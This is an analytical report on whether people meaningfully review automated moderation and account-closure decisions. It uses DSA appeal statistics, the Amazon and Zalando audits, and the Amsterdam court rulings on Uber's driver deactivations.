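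A platform might try to avoid the problem by letting software grant complaints and sending every rejection to a person. Honest sellers would have little reason to object, but the article covers decisions in either direction. If software granted the complaint of a seller who had copied a brand owner's design, the copy would go back on sale without any person having looked at it.

### The figures for late 2025

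Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report on their moderation twice a year. The reports for July to December 2025 were the first to use a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that earlier reports differed in format, labels and categories. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the platforms' self-reported figures and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided, or 39.1%.

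| Service | Complaints | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| All that disclosed outcomes | 45,325,694 | 39.1% |

The combined reversal rate of 39.1% drops to 35.5% without TikTok, which received about a third of these complaints. Leaving out SHEIN, Google Shopping and Amazon instead lowers it to about 35%, so the shopping services raise the average noticeably despite their small share of the total. The 39.1% excludes another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not disclose their outcomes.

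According to the Commission's February 2026 release, users had appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems since the act began to apply, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. The Commission published this shortly before the late-2025 reports were due, so the 30% figure probably covers earlier periods. The gap between 30% and 39.1% might mean that platforms now correct more mistakes, that their software makes more of them, or that they count differently under the new template.

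The number of complaints also affects what Article 20(6) can reasonably demand. If a reviewer works 900 hours in half a year and takes ten minutes per complaint, TikTok would need about 2,850 full-time reviewers to have a person read every complaint, and Amazon would need about 80. Even at an hour per complaint, which leaves time to check an invoice with a supplier, Amazon would need about 475. On its *Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, Amazon says it employs thousands of people, including software developers and investigators, to protect its store from counterfeits and fraud. The objection that people couldn't read every complaint is therefore much weaker for a marketplace than for a social network, at least at current volumes.

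### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A hypothetical marketplace can show how far apart the two rates may be. Its software removes 1,000,000 listings in six months, and 5% of the removals, or 50,000, are wrong. Only 10% of the wronged sellers appeal, which makes 5,000 appeals. The rest miss the notice or decide that the product isn't worth the trouble. Of the 950,000 sellers whose listings did break the rules, 0.5% also appeal, which adds 4,750 appeals.

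Reviewers restore 90% of the wrongly removed listings that reach them (4,500) and, by mistake, 10% of the rightly removed ones (475). The marketplace therefore reverses 4,975 of the 9,750 decisions reviewed and reports a reversal rate of 51%. But it corrects only 4,500 of its 50,000 wrongful removals (9%), and the other 45,500 lawful listings stay down.

A marketplace could make appealing so easy that every wronged seller does it, without any change in the accuracy of its software or its reviewers.

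| Wrong removals | Wronged sellers who appeal | Appeals | Reversed | Reversal rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 9,750 | 4,975 | 51% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 54,750 | 45,475 | 83% | 90% |
| 1% | 100% | 14,950 | 9,495 | 64% | 90% |

The reversal rate rises from 51% to 83%, which could be mistaken for worse performance, although ten times as many sellers have had wrongful removals reversed. In the bottom row, the marketplace has also improved its software, so only 1% of removals are wrong. Its reversal rate is still higher than that of the marketplace in the top row. The top-row marketplace performs worst, making five times as many errors and leaving most of them uncorrected, but a regulator who ranked the three from lowest to highest reversal rate would put it first.

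How often a platform errs also depends on its total number of decisions, which the reversal rate leaves out. SHEIN's 93.5% rate amounts to about 481,000 reversed decisions. That would be about 0.5% of all its decisions if it had made 100 million in that half-year, but 48% if it had made one million.

The common template has a separate table for automated moderation. Maynard explains, alongside a dashboard of the same reports, that platforms use it to enter the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated means by service and language. Precision is the share of removals that were right, and recall is the share of offending listings that the software detected. Accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a listing alone. Since platforms report these figures themselves, Maynard seems wrong to call the reversal rate "the closest thing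 the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate".

Accuracy can look excellent when precision and recall do not. Suppose the invented marketplace has 100 million listings and its software misses 50,000 offending ones, in addition to its 50,000 wrong removals. Precision and recall are both 95%, but accuracy is 99.9% because nearly all listings are lawful and the software correctly leaves them alone. Software that removed nothing would still be 99% accurate. Precision matters most to the bottle company, while a shopper worried about fakes should look at recall.

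Even a reported precision is only as reliable as the method used to find mistakes. If a platform counted only the removals it later reversed as mistakes, it would find 4,975 in the top row of the table and report an error rate of about 0.5%, when the real rate is 5%. To find the real rate, it would have to recheck a random sample of removals.

### Why shopping platforms reverse so many decisions

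Bad filters are the obvious explanation for SHEIN's 93.5% reversal rate, though it is hard to see why they would affect SHEIN so much more than Amazon, which also scans listings by keyword and image. If reviewers nearly always reach the right answer, the rate means that nearly everyone who complained to SHEIN had a good case. The reviewers in the invented example restore only 90% of wrongly removed listings, so they could not reach 93.5% even if every appeal came from a wronged seller. Maynard reads the marketplace figures as consistent with platforms reversing many contested product removals on a second look, which would fit software that matches keywords and images without understanding the product.

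New documents could produce the same reversal rate even if the software were much better. A platform may remove a child's night light because the seller has not supplied a safety certificate, and restore it when the certificate arrives. Both decisions are right on the evidence available at the time. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the seller appeals they studied. Sellers of physical products can send invoices, test reports and licences, while the author of a deleted video usually has nothing comparable, which may partly explain why YouTube's rate is so much lower. The night light's seller still suffers a loss, which a request for the certificate before the removal would have prevented.

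A high reversal rate could also mean that reviewers are too lenient and are overturning correct decisions. Restoring a listing takes a click, while rejecting a complaint means writing reasons that the seller can take to an outside body. The platform also earns money when the product sells. If the reviewers in the invented example restored 95% of the listings they reviewed, the marketplace would report a 95% reversal rate whatever its error rate. With the 9,750 appeals in the top row, it would also put about 4,500 listings that broke the rules back on sale.

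Users who report illegal products can also complain when the platform does nothing, so some reversals take a listing down instead of restoring it. In its definitions for outside researchers, Amazon counts complaints "related to content or notices" together, so its 67.1% reversal rate doesn't show what share of blocked sellers got their listings back.

The act also lets platforms suspend users who repeatedly file manifestly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1,654,304 such suspensions in the half-year, almost 92% of them at YouTube. If people with weak cases stop complaining, the remaining cases are stronger and the reversal rate goes up. But YouTube has one of the lowest reversal rates despite making most of the suspensions, so this effect can't be decisive.

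Maynard warns that services define a complaint differently, so their totals are not comparable. SHEIN sends users with a grievance about their account to its customer service, and if it logs routine requests there as complaints, many may be resolved in the user's favour even though no earlier decision was wrong. A merchant who corrects a wrong price on Google Shopping and requests another review might also count as a successful complainant. The totals combine partial and full reversals. Google splits its figures into several sub-reports, which Maynard had to add up where Google gave no overall total. Platforms can also revise their reports. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, published its report in February 2026 and replaced it in April, according to its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026).

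New documents and differing counts probably explain much of the gap between shops and social networks. Both reflect how shops work, and they are little evidence of whether the filters are good. Platforms could help settle this by publishing how many reversals followed new evidence, how many restored a listing, and how reviewers did on a random sample of uncontested cases. Amazon offers regulator-vetted researchers complaint data by national store and date, including the number of reversals and the median time to a decision. Researchers could at least use this data to check whether complaints and reversals jump after Amazon changes a filter.

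### What the outside bodies decide

Users took 14,989 disputes with very large platforms to outside bodies in the second half of 2025, or about one for every 1,800 complaints that the platforms had rejected. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 6,641 of them, or 85.5%. According to the Commission, in the first half of the year they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The difference doesn't show that platforms got worse, because the later figure covers more services and the earlier one is a share of closed cases, which can include cases that a body closed without deciding.

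People who go this far have usually lost once already and still think they are right, so their cases should be stronger than average. Some platforms also lose by default. Appeals Centre Europe is an outside body that deals mainly with social media. Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that more than three quarters of its decisions overturned the platform, but sometimes only because the platform had not sent it the disputed content. If 3,000 (an invented figure) of the 7,770 decisions were defaults of this kind, platforms would have lost 76% of the cases that somebody examined.

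Defaults may be especially common in account suspensions, where sellers have the most to lose. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, says that in the vast majority of these cases platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content the Centre needs for an independent review. If Amazon sent no file on a suspended seller, an outside expert would have the seller's invoices but not the evidence of fraud that Amazon says it has. The seller might well win, and Amazon would have a plausible reason not to follow the decision.

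Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which just over 3,300 fell within its scope, most of them about Facebook. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) links public awareness of the right to out-of-court dispute settlement with how prominently each platform points users to it. SHEIN's *Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement (ODS) Guide* describes the process and when SHEIN may decline to take part.

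The payment rule can't be putting much pressure on the very large platforms yet. If each lost case cost a platform €300, the 6,641 losses would cost them about €2 million in total. Husovec expected the cost to matter only if many people used the right, and few people have used it so far.

### Enforcement

The Commission supervises very large platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In October 2025 it made preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, partly over their content moderation mechanisms, according to PPC Land's *Shein faces EU probe over child safety failures and addictive design* (2026). A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer.

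The Commission's action against marketplaces has concentrated on products that should have been removed. It opened formal proceedings against SHEIN in February 2026, after requesting information about illegal content, the protection of minors and SHEIN's notice and takedown mechanism (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Services Act Shein becomes the latest VLOP to face formal proceedings*, 2026). A takedown mechanism handles reports of illegal listings, so scrutiny of it tests whether SHEIN removes enough listings, while a wrongly blocked seller needs someone to check whether it removes too many.

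In August 2026 a German court ruled partly in favour of a Bavarian consumer group that had sued Amazon. Brandstätter (2026), in *Amazon must improve recommender transparency and reporting tools, German court rules*, reports that Amazon has to change how it presents information about content moderation and about reporting illegal content. Amazon has permission to appeal. Clearer information may lead more people to complain, but Brandstätter lists no changes to how Amazon's staff supervise the answers to complaints.

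Temu, a marketplace for cheap goods, was fined €200 million for failing to properly assess the risk that illegal products were on sale, according to the European Consumer Centre in Spain's *Brussels fines Temu €200 million for selling illegal products on its platform* (2026). The fine is about a hundred times the €2 million that all the very large platforms together might have paid for outside disputes they lost in half a year. A marketplace that compares the two sums has good reason to set its filters to remove more listings and to correct mistakes only when sellers complain.

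## How auditors tested complaint handling at Amazon and Zalando

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires a qualified person to supervise decisions on complaints, but a seller who gets an answer can't see whether this happened. The act's main check is a yearly audit, in which every very large online platform must pay an independent firm to examine whether it met its duties under the act. Amazon hired KPMG, and Zalando, an online fashion retailer based in Berlin, hired Deloitte. In August 2025 both firms gave a negative overall opinion, but neither reported a failure in the human supervision of complaints. At Zalando, the evidence for that supervision was statements by staff, summaries of the cases and a list of the reviewers' qualifications.

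### Who pays and who sets the standard

The act forbids audit fees that depend on the result. It also bars a firm from auditing a platform if it has recently sold that platform other services related to the matters under audit, but it allows unrelated services. Deloitte says in its report on Zalando that it also provides the company with tax, advisory and assurance services. As in financial auditing, a firm that wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient.

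The platform also has a lot of influence over what it has to prove. The act doesn't put numbers on words such as "timely" and "diligent", so somebody has to turn them into benchmarks that an auditor can check. KPMG's *Independent practitioner's assurance report* leaves this to Amazon's management, along with interpreting the requirements and making the initial decision about which ones apply. Google accepts the same responsibilities in the audit of its app store.

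KPMG assesses whether the requirements Amazon applied are appropriate and complete, but it can only recommend changes. After KPMG made a recommendation about how Amazon handles reports of illegal listings, Amazon re-evaluated its benchmarks, concluded that they were in line with best industry practice and declined to act on the recommendation. Amazon removed the rest of its explanation from the public version as confidential.

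### From a sample to a negative opinion

An auditor can test a company's controls, the internal checks that should catch mistakes, or examine individual cases. Deloitte examined cases at Zalando because it could not rely on the company's controls. Neither method covers everything a platform did in a year, so auditors draw samples and aim for "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence that still leaves room for error.

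If 5% of a platform's notices to sellers lack something the law requires, a random sample of 60 notices has about a 95% chance of including at least one such notice, while a sample of 25 has a 72% chance.

The auditor then has to decide how many faults are too many, a judgment called materiality. KPMG used a threshold of 5% in its samples, so a sample of 60 notices would pass with three faulty ones but fail with four. A platform that sends a million notices a year could send tens of thousands of faulty ones and still pass. Deloitte set no such threshold for Zalando's handling of notices and complaints, so a lapse that KPMG would tolerate at Amazon could count as a failure at Zalando.

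The overall audit opinion is almost no evidence of how a platform handles complaints, because under the EU's regulation on these audits, a negative conclusion on any one requirement makes the whole opinion negative, even if the platform fixes the problem during the year. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 audits and counts 19 negative overall opinions, although only 6% of the conclusions on individual requirements were negative. If each of 88 requirements had an independent 6% chance of failing, a platform would avoid a negative opinion about once in 230 audits. Real failures cluster, so platforms avoid negative opinions more often than that.

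### What Amazon left out of its notices

KPMG reached conclusions on Amazon's compliance with 88 requirements for July 2024 to June 2025. Amazon met 81 of them, though KPMG added comments on some. It failed two others only during the first half of the period, one of which was the duty to process reports of illegal content diligently. The other five failures concerned what Amazon tells people about its decisions.

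Amazon takes reports about listings through five processes. KPMG found that in one of them, the online form for reporting infringements, Amazon failed to tell some people what it had decided. These cases made up more than 5% of KPMG's sample. A small designer who reports a copy of her bottle through the form and hears nothing can't tell whether Amazon rejected the report or is still considering it. Amazon also doesn't tell her how to challenge the decision.

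The remaining four failures concerned statements of reasons. An earlier audit had found that some lacked a specific legal ground or did not disclose the use of automation. In response, Amazon set out a timetable for repairs in its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), but the faults remained during the second half of 2024. KPMG therefore sampled only statements from January to June 2025. More than 5% of them still did not disclose the use of automation. KPMG's summary gives only that threshold, so the share might have been 6% or far higher.

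This omission can make a decision harder to contest. Suppose Amazon's notice about the steel bottle wrongly matched to a registered design mentions the design but not the software. The seller may reasonably assume that somebody at Amazon compared the two shapes and found them too similar. He might pay a lawyer to argue about design law, or give up because an expert seems to have decided against him. If he knew that software had made the match, he could point out that perhaps nobody had compared the shapes and ask for a person to check the design register. Knowing that software was involved could also help a seller who loses five listings in a week suspect a faulty filter sooner.

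This harm is limited because an extract from the register is good evidence whether a person or software made the first decision, and Article 20(6) requires human supervision of the complaint even if the seller doesn't know that software was involved. The missing information probably matters most when the seller is deciding whether to complain.

None of Amazon's seven failures concerned Article 20. Amazon presumably passed on that article, because KPMG makes a recommendation wherever its conclusion is less than fully positive, and Amazon's reply lists no recommendation for it. KPMG also repeated Amazon's checks on a random selection of figures in the two transparency reports from the period and found the figures complete and accurate, which is useful evidence that Amazon can count its decisions properly.

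### Amazon's reply

In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2025), sent to the European Commission on 29 September, Amazon promised to review its templates for both kinds of notice by the end of the year. It also planned to train staff to follow the procedure for informing people who report listings, which suggests that human error caused at least some of the missing answers. Amazon said it would also check that it spots new situations in which it owes the seller a statement of reasons.

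Amazon wrote that it was "reassured" that none of the findings affected the selling experience. This is hard to accept, because a statement of reasons is often the first thing a blocked seller reads, and an incomplete one can affect what the seller does next. Amazon may mean that no finding showed it removing a lawful listing by mistake. That is true of the failures KPMG lists, but KPMG was not measuring how often such mistakes happen.

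Amazon rejected a recommendation to let people report illegal products without logging in. It argued that an account is free, requires only an email address or phone number, and helps the company answer reports and detect abusive ones. Sellers who face false reports from competitors have some reason to agree.

The deadline for the repairs, the end of December, falls halfway through the next audit period if it again runs from July to June. Amazon could meet its own deadline and still receive a negative opinion for the first six months, as it did for two requirements in the 2025 audit.

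### What counted as proof at Zalando

Zalando is a much smaller test of complaint handling. It sells its own stock and partners' goods, but only the partner business, which made up 32.1% of sales by value in 2025, falls under the act, according to Zalando's *Explanatory Note on content moderation* (2026). Zalando checks partners' pictures and descriptions and uploads them itself. It told Deloitte's auditors, through its transparency reports, that it does not use automated means to moderate content after publication.

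The two transparency reports that Deloitte examined list 11 complaints in October 2024 and 9 in April 2025. Zalando reversed its decision in 4 of the first group and 3 of the second, a combined rate of 35%. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The median time to a decision rose from 13 days to 21, but Deloitte could not verify these medians from Zalando's data. It confirmed that the reports contained the reversal numbers, which is a weaker check than tracing each reversal back to a case.

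Deloitte tested Zalando's complaint handling under Article 20(4) by comparing summaries of sampled cases with the company's own definitions. Zalando defines "timely" as "as soon as practically feasible", taking into account the risk and the work needed. It defines "diligent" as reviewing all available information, including a reply from the affected partner where necessary. Deloitte found the sampled cases met these definitions. For Article 20(5), it confirmed that each complainant received a reasoned decision and information about outside dispute bodies. Zalando had to send that decision "without undue delay", which it defines as "as soon as possible".

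Zalando had set itself a limit of 30 business days for answering reports of illegal products, and Deloitte found five late answers in its sample. Complaints had no numerical limit and only had to be handled "as soon as possible". That standard is hard to fail, so a median of 21 days could pass the audit.

Deloitte also concluded from the sampled cases that Zalando had not needed to lift any restriction, even though the company reported seven reversals. Most likely, the successful complainants had reported a product, and Zalando at first refused to act but later agreed with them and took the product down. The sample may instead have missed the relevant cases. Deloitte describes no case in which a partner got a listing back, which is the kind of case a blocked seller would most want the auditor to examine.

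Deloitte tested human supervision under Article 20(6) in two main steps. It first asked the responsible staff, who said that only designated people process complaints, and then read the sampled case summaries to confirm that a designated person had handled each complaint and that none had been decided automatically. Next, it obtained a summary of each reviewer's position, professional experience and training on the act, and judged the reviewers qualified. At the end of the audit, managers confirmed that nothing significant had changed. Deloitte then gave a positive conclusion without comments.

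These checks establish that a complaint process is running and that named people take part in it. Deloitte would probably have noticed if Zalando had let software or untrained people answer complaints. The reviewers' qualifications are evidence of competence, and the case summaries may show what information they considered. Deloitte did not report checking how long reviewers spent on a case or whether they could reverse a colleague's decision without asking a superior. Zalando had about 20 complaints across two reports, so time was probably not a problem there, but it could easily be one at a platform with hundreds of thousands.

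Deloitte also did not test whether the reviewers were right. It could have given the same 20 complaints to an independent specialist, without revealing Zalando's answers, and compared the results. If 10% of Amazon's decisions were wrong, a random sample of 400 complaints would normally give an error rate within about three percentage points of that. Checking the sample would take one specialist ten weeks at an hour per complaint. Specialists would sometimes disagree about difficult trademark cases, so the auditor would need a second opinion on those, but even a rough error rate would help a seller more than a list of training courses.

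Zalando's pass is also little evidence of whether its reviewers resist automation bias, because people had made the original decisions and the reviewers had no software verdict to defer to. Amazon's reviewers may see a match score before the seller's evidence. If they do, a pass on the same article would require much stronger proof.

### Late answers and the advice to automate

The four negative conclusions about Zalando concerned how it handled reports and the data it published. Besides the five late answers, Deloitte found three cases in which Zalando had told someone it would restrict a product but had not carried out the restriction as documented. The spreadsheet staff used to track reports contained empty fields and error messages, and staff had been inconsistent in deciding which reports fell under the act.

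Deloitte advised Zalando to meet its deadlines for handling reports of illegal products by "increasing the level of automation and/or allocation of further resources". The advice does not cover complaints, so it does not conflict with Article 20(6). Whether it would weaken human control depends on what Zalando automates, and Deloitte did not distinguish between software that helps reviewers and software that takes over their work. Software could help by reminding reviewers of deadlines or checking that a promised restriction has taken effect. But if it decided whether a product is illegal, no person would have to be involved until someone complained.

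Zalando introduced a central ticketing system in July 2025. A much smaller share of reports led to action afterwards, according to the February edition of its *Explanatory Note on content moderation* (2026) and the August edition.

| Zalando's figures | Reports of illegal or unsuitable content | Led to action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published October 2024 | 731 | 621 | 85% |
| Published April 2025 | 1,287 | 933 | 72% |
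| July to December 2025 | 1,668 | 477 | 29% |
| January to June 2026 | 1,269 | 391 | 31% |

This drop could have occurred because reviewers suddenly became much stricter about evidence, or because software rejected weak reports. Zalando says that members of its expert teams review each report, which counts against the software explanation. A change in counting seems more likely than either. Deloitte had found that the older figures could not be verified and might include too many reports and actions, and the newer figures also cover customers' own pages on the site. Any judgment of Zalando's reviewers based on the 2024 figures would therefore rely on that spreadsheet.

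### The other marketplaces

Human supervision is one of the easier duties for platforms to pass in an audit. In KPMG's comparison, 90% of the conclusions on Article 20(6), which covers this duty, were fully positive. For the duty to inform complainants of the outcome, 24% of the conclusions were negative, and for the duty to inform people who had reported content, 43% were. KPMG audits Amazon and so has an interest in how readers see these audits, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Auditors can tell from its date whether an answer was late, but a reviewer who approves everything without reading it may leave the same name and training record in the file as a careful one.

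Temu had not published an audit by December 2025, although the Commission designated it as a very large platform in May 2024. AliExpress, a marketplace owned by China's Alibaba, is under closer supervision. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted AliExpress's commitments under Digital Services Act* describes commitments from June 2025 that cover the platform's internal complaint procedures. They last five years, and an independent trustee monitors them and reports to the Commission every year. The European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding* adds that AliExpress must make its internal monitoring available for audits.

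A trustee who follows one company for years could learn much more about its reviewers than an auditor who reads a sample of case summaries, but only if the trustee checks whether complaints are resolved correctly. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, but the fine was for failing to assess and reduce the risks of illegal products, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026).

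Platforms published their latest audits in late November and early December 2025. If they keep to that timetable, the next reports should show before the end of 2026 whether Amazon now tells sellers when software made the decision, and whether Zalando's new system produces figures that an auditor can verify.

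## Uber's driver deactivations: when human review counts as real

Deloitte accepted staff statements and case summaries as evidence that qualified people supervised Zalando's complaint handling. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal demanded stronger evidence from Uber. Uber said its employees had investigated suspected fraud before closing drivers' accounts. For three of the four drivers who sued, the court found nothing to show that this review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which also protects some marketplace sellers.

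### Who can rely on Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing a driver's account has both kinds of effect, because it ends a contract and cuts off income. An automatic reminder to renew a licence has no such effect. The legal scholar Metikoš (2023), who annotated the Amsterdam judgments, describes the article as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. On that reading, a platform can break the law even if the driver never objects.

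Under the article's three exceptions, software may decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A platform that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A platform that wants to suspend a seller can therefore have a person take a real part in the decision before it takes effect, in which case Article 22 does not apply. It can also let software decide under one of the exceptions and make a person available afterwards. If no exception applies, a suspension decided by software alone is unlawful even if the seller can appeal to a person.

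The GDPR protects people, not companies. If the owner of the steel-bottle business trades in her own name, suspending her seller account is a decision about her, but if she trades through a limited company, it is a decision about the company. She might argue that the software had assessed her personally, for instance by linking her identity document to a banned account, but that case is much harder to make. Her company can still complain under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, which covers both companies and individuals.

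European regulators' guidance on Article 22 says that human oversight of a decision must be meaningful and not just symbolic, so a platform can't escape the article by having an employee click "approve" on everything. The Dutch government quoted this guidance in an answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The guidance also says that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice later held in its SCHUFA ruling that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the outcome mainly depends on it. A Staten-Generaal document explains that this applies even when a person makes the final decision.

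### Four drivers and a risk team in Kraków

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) brought the case for four former drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon. According to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*, Uber had dismissed each of them after flagging "fraudulent activity", which they denied. Nobody had reported the alleged fraud to the police. The union said Uber had not shown the drivers its evidence or let them appeal.

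*Uber judgment*, law firm BDK Advokati's summary of the appeal, numbers the drivers from 1 to 4. Uber sent messages accusing drivers 1, 2 and 4 of fraud without saying what they had done, but it described the behaviour at issue to driver 3. It told all four that its decision was final and that they could not get their accounts back.

Uber argued that software only started the process. Its program applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated. The team's protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* adds that two employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account.

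A two-person rule can protect drivers well if both people review each case themselves. Suppose the software wrongly flags ten drivers and each reviewer independently recognises half of these mistakes. Either reviewer can prevent a deactivation, so on average two or three of the ten drivers lose their accounts. If the second reviewer always copies the first, five lose them, and if neither looks at the file, all ten do. Uber's description of its rules is consistent with any of these outcomes.

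In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's explanation and ruled that there had been meaningful human intervention. The same court had recently reached the opposite result in a separate case. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes how the court treated those deactivations as solely automated and gave Uber one week to undo them. But Uber had not appeared in that case, so the court decided it by default, without testing any evidence about the risk team.

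The four drivers appealed. On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal issued three linked judgments on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. In the deactivation case it reversed the District Court's finding on human review for drivers 1, 2 and 4 and held that Uber had breached Article 22, but driver 3 lost the appeal.

### The evidence that was missing

The District Court was satisfied with the description of the risk team, but the Court of Appeal, considering much the same description, wanted some proof that the team's work had affected the result. BDK Advokati reports that Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted drivers 1, 2 and 4 or let them give their side.

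According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, Uber also gave the court no examples or figures showing that the risk team had spoken to other drivers after a warning and a temporary block, then used those conversations to decide whether to make the block permanent. Even a few such cases would have been some evidence that the software's suspicion did not determine the outcome on its own.

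The ruling leaves open the possibility that the staff in Kraków studied trip records carefully and reached the right answer each time, but only Uber could have proved it. Uber worried that disclosing details of its anti-fraud process would help fraudsters get around it. That concern is reasonable for the detection rules but hardly applies to a count of results. If the team had examined 2,000 flagged drivers in a year and cleared 600, for example, Uber could have told the court without revealing any of the rules.

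Uber said that it had held a personal interview with Driver 3 before deactivating his account, and he did not dispute this. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible. This part of the reasoning is weaker, because an interviewer may have no power to change the outcome and may already have made up their mind. A colleague might do a more serious review by comparing the driver's GPS records with the passenger's complaint, without phoning him. Still, speaking to the driver is a sensible way to find mistakes that don't show up in the records, because he can explain a detour that looks like fraud on a map.

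### A €584,000 penalty for keeping the explanation back

The Court of Appeal also ruled on drivers' right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets a person ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision and its expected consequences. Uber refused to provide this, saying its fraud detection was a trade secret. The court found a complete refusal disproportionate and ordered Uber to explain its decisions to drivers 1, 2 and 4. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the explanation had to include the factors Uber had considered and, at an aggregate level, their weight.

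On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. Uber had given them more information about the human review, but not about the profiling or the logic of the software. It also repeated its argument that the decisions had not been automated, which the Court of Appeal had already rejected. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model.

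By then the penalty had reached €584,000, equivalent to 146 days of non-compliance at €4,000 a day, and it was still growing at that rate. The judge refused to cap the payments and considered them a sufficient incentive. That may have been optimistic, since they come to about €1.5 million a year and Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion. The penalty was for withholding an explanation, and the court didn't reexamine whether the Kraków reviews had been adequate.

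An explanation also makes later human review more useful, as a statement of reasons does for a seller. A driver who knows that the software counted six long detours can show a road-closure notice for each one.

### Two marketplace reviewers

The Uber case adds a fifth condition, records, to the four for meaningful human involvement (authority, competence, information and time). Without records, a company can't prove that its reviewers met the other four conditions. The five conditions fit the court's reasoning and can be applied to a shopping platform, though the court did not set out a five-part test in these words.

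Two hypothetical reviewers, Ines and Tom, work for different marketplaces. At each, software flags sole traders for suspected counterfeit sales, and no account closes until the reviewer acts.

| Condition | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can clear a seller without asking anyone | Can confirm a closure, but needs a supervisor's approval to reject one |
| Competence | Five years of experience checking suppliers' invoices | A law degree and a course on trademarks |
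| Information | The listing, the complaint, the invoices and the seller's reply | The software's score and one photograph |
| Time | About 10 cases a day | About 400 cases a day |
| Records | Her reasons, the documents she opened and every seller she cleared | His name and the time of his click |

Ines would probably pass, because she can find out whether the software is wrong and act on what she finds, and her employer can prove it later. She doesn't need to disagree with the software often, because it may be right most of the time.

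Tom would fail, although he may know more about trademark law than Ines does. He has 72 seconds per case in an eight-hour day, and he doesn't see the invoices that could clear an honest seller. An audit that checked only who had handled each case and what training they had would pass him. A second signature from a colleague with the same screen and workload would add little.

Some of Tom's problems are easier to fix than others. His employer could start letting him clear sellers on his own tomorrow, but he would still have only a score and a photograph to go on. Giving him the invoices would help only if he also had time to read them. To allow as much time per case as Ines has, the marketplace would have to replace him with 40 reviewers, so it has a strong incentive to make the software flag fewer honest sellers.

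Good records would also let a court check whether a reviewer ever disagrees with the software. If 2% of the flags are wrong, a reviewer who catches every mistake has only about a 0.2% chance of finding none in 300 cases. So if Tom has confirmed 300 closures in a row, either he isn't catching the mistakes or the software's error rate is well under 2%. The court would need an independent check of some cases to tell which.

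The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on draft guidance on the same question in March 2025 and announced the finished version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Under the draft, reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when necessary. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an English version of the draft, gives the example of a civil servant who used to assess a family's finances by talking to them at home and now has only an online form. Some situations are too complex for a form, so the draft recommends letting the assessor depart from it. Tom would need the same freedom if a seller had lost her invoices in a flood but could put him in touch with her supplier.

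A marketplace can still let software choose which sellers to investigate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public authorities can use automated selection without a specific law if it directs meaningful human review and they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination. Ines's marketplace works in much the same way, because she decides what happens to the sellers whose files the software picks.

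### How far the judgment reaches

The Amsterdam ruling comes from one appeal court and concerns four drivers, one of whom lost. Courts in other countries can follow its reasoning but do not have to. BDK Advokati, a Serbian law firm, considers the ruling useful guidance because Serbia's data protection law mirrors the GDPR, though this is the firm's recommendation, not a Serbian court's decision.

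The outcome also depended heavily on what Uber failed to prove. A platform with the same software and a similar risk team might win if it kept notes of each investigation. Many marketplaces already ask sellers for invoices or a written reply, and they could argue that this is similar to driver 3's interview. A court would then have to decide whether anyone had read the documents, which was not an issue in driver 3's case.

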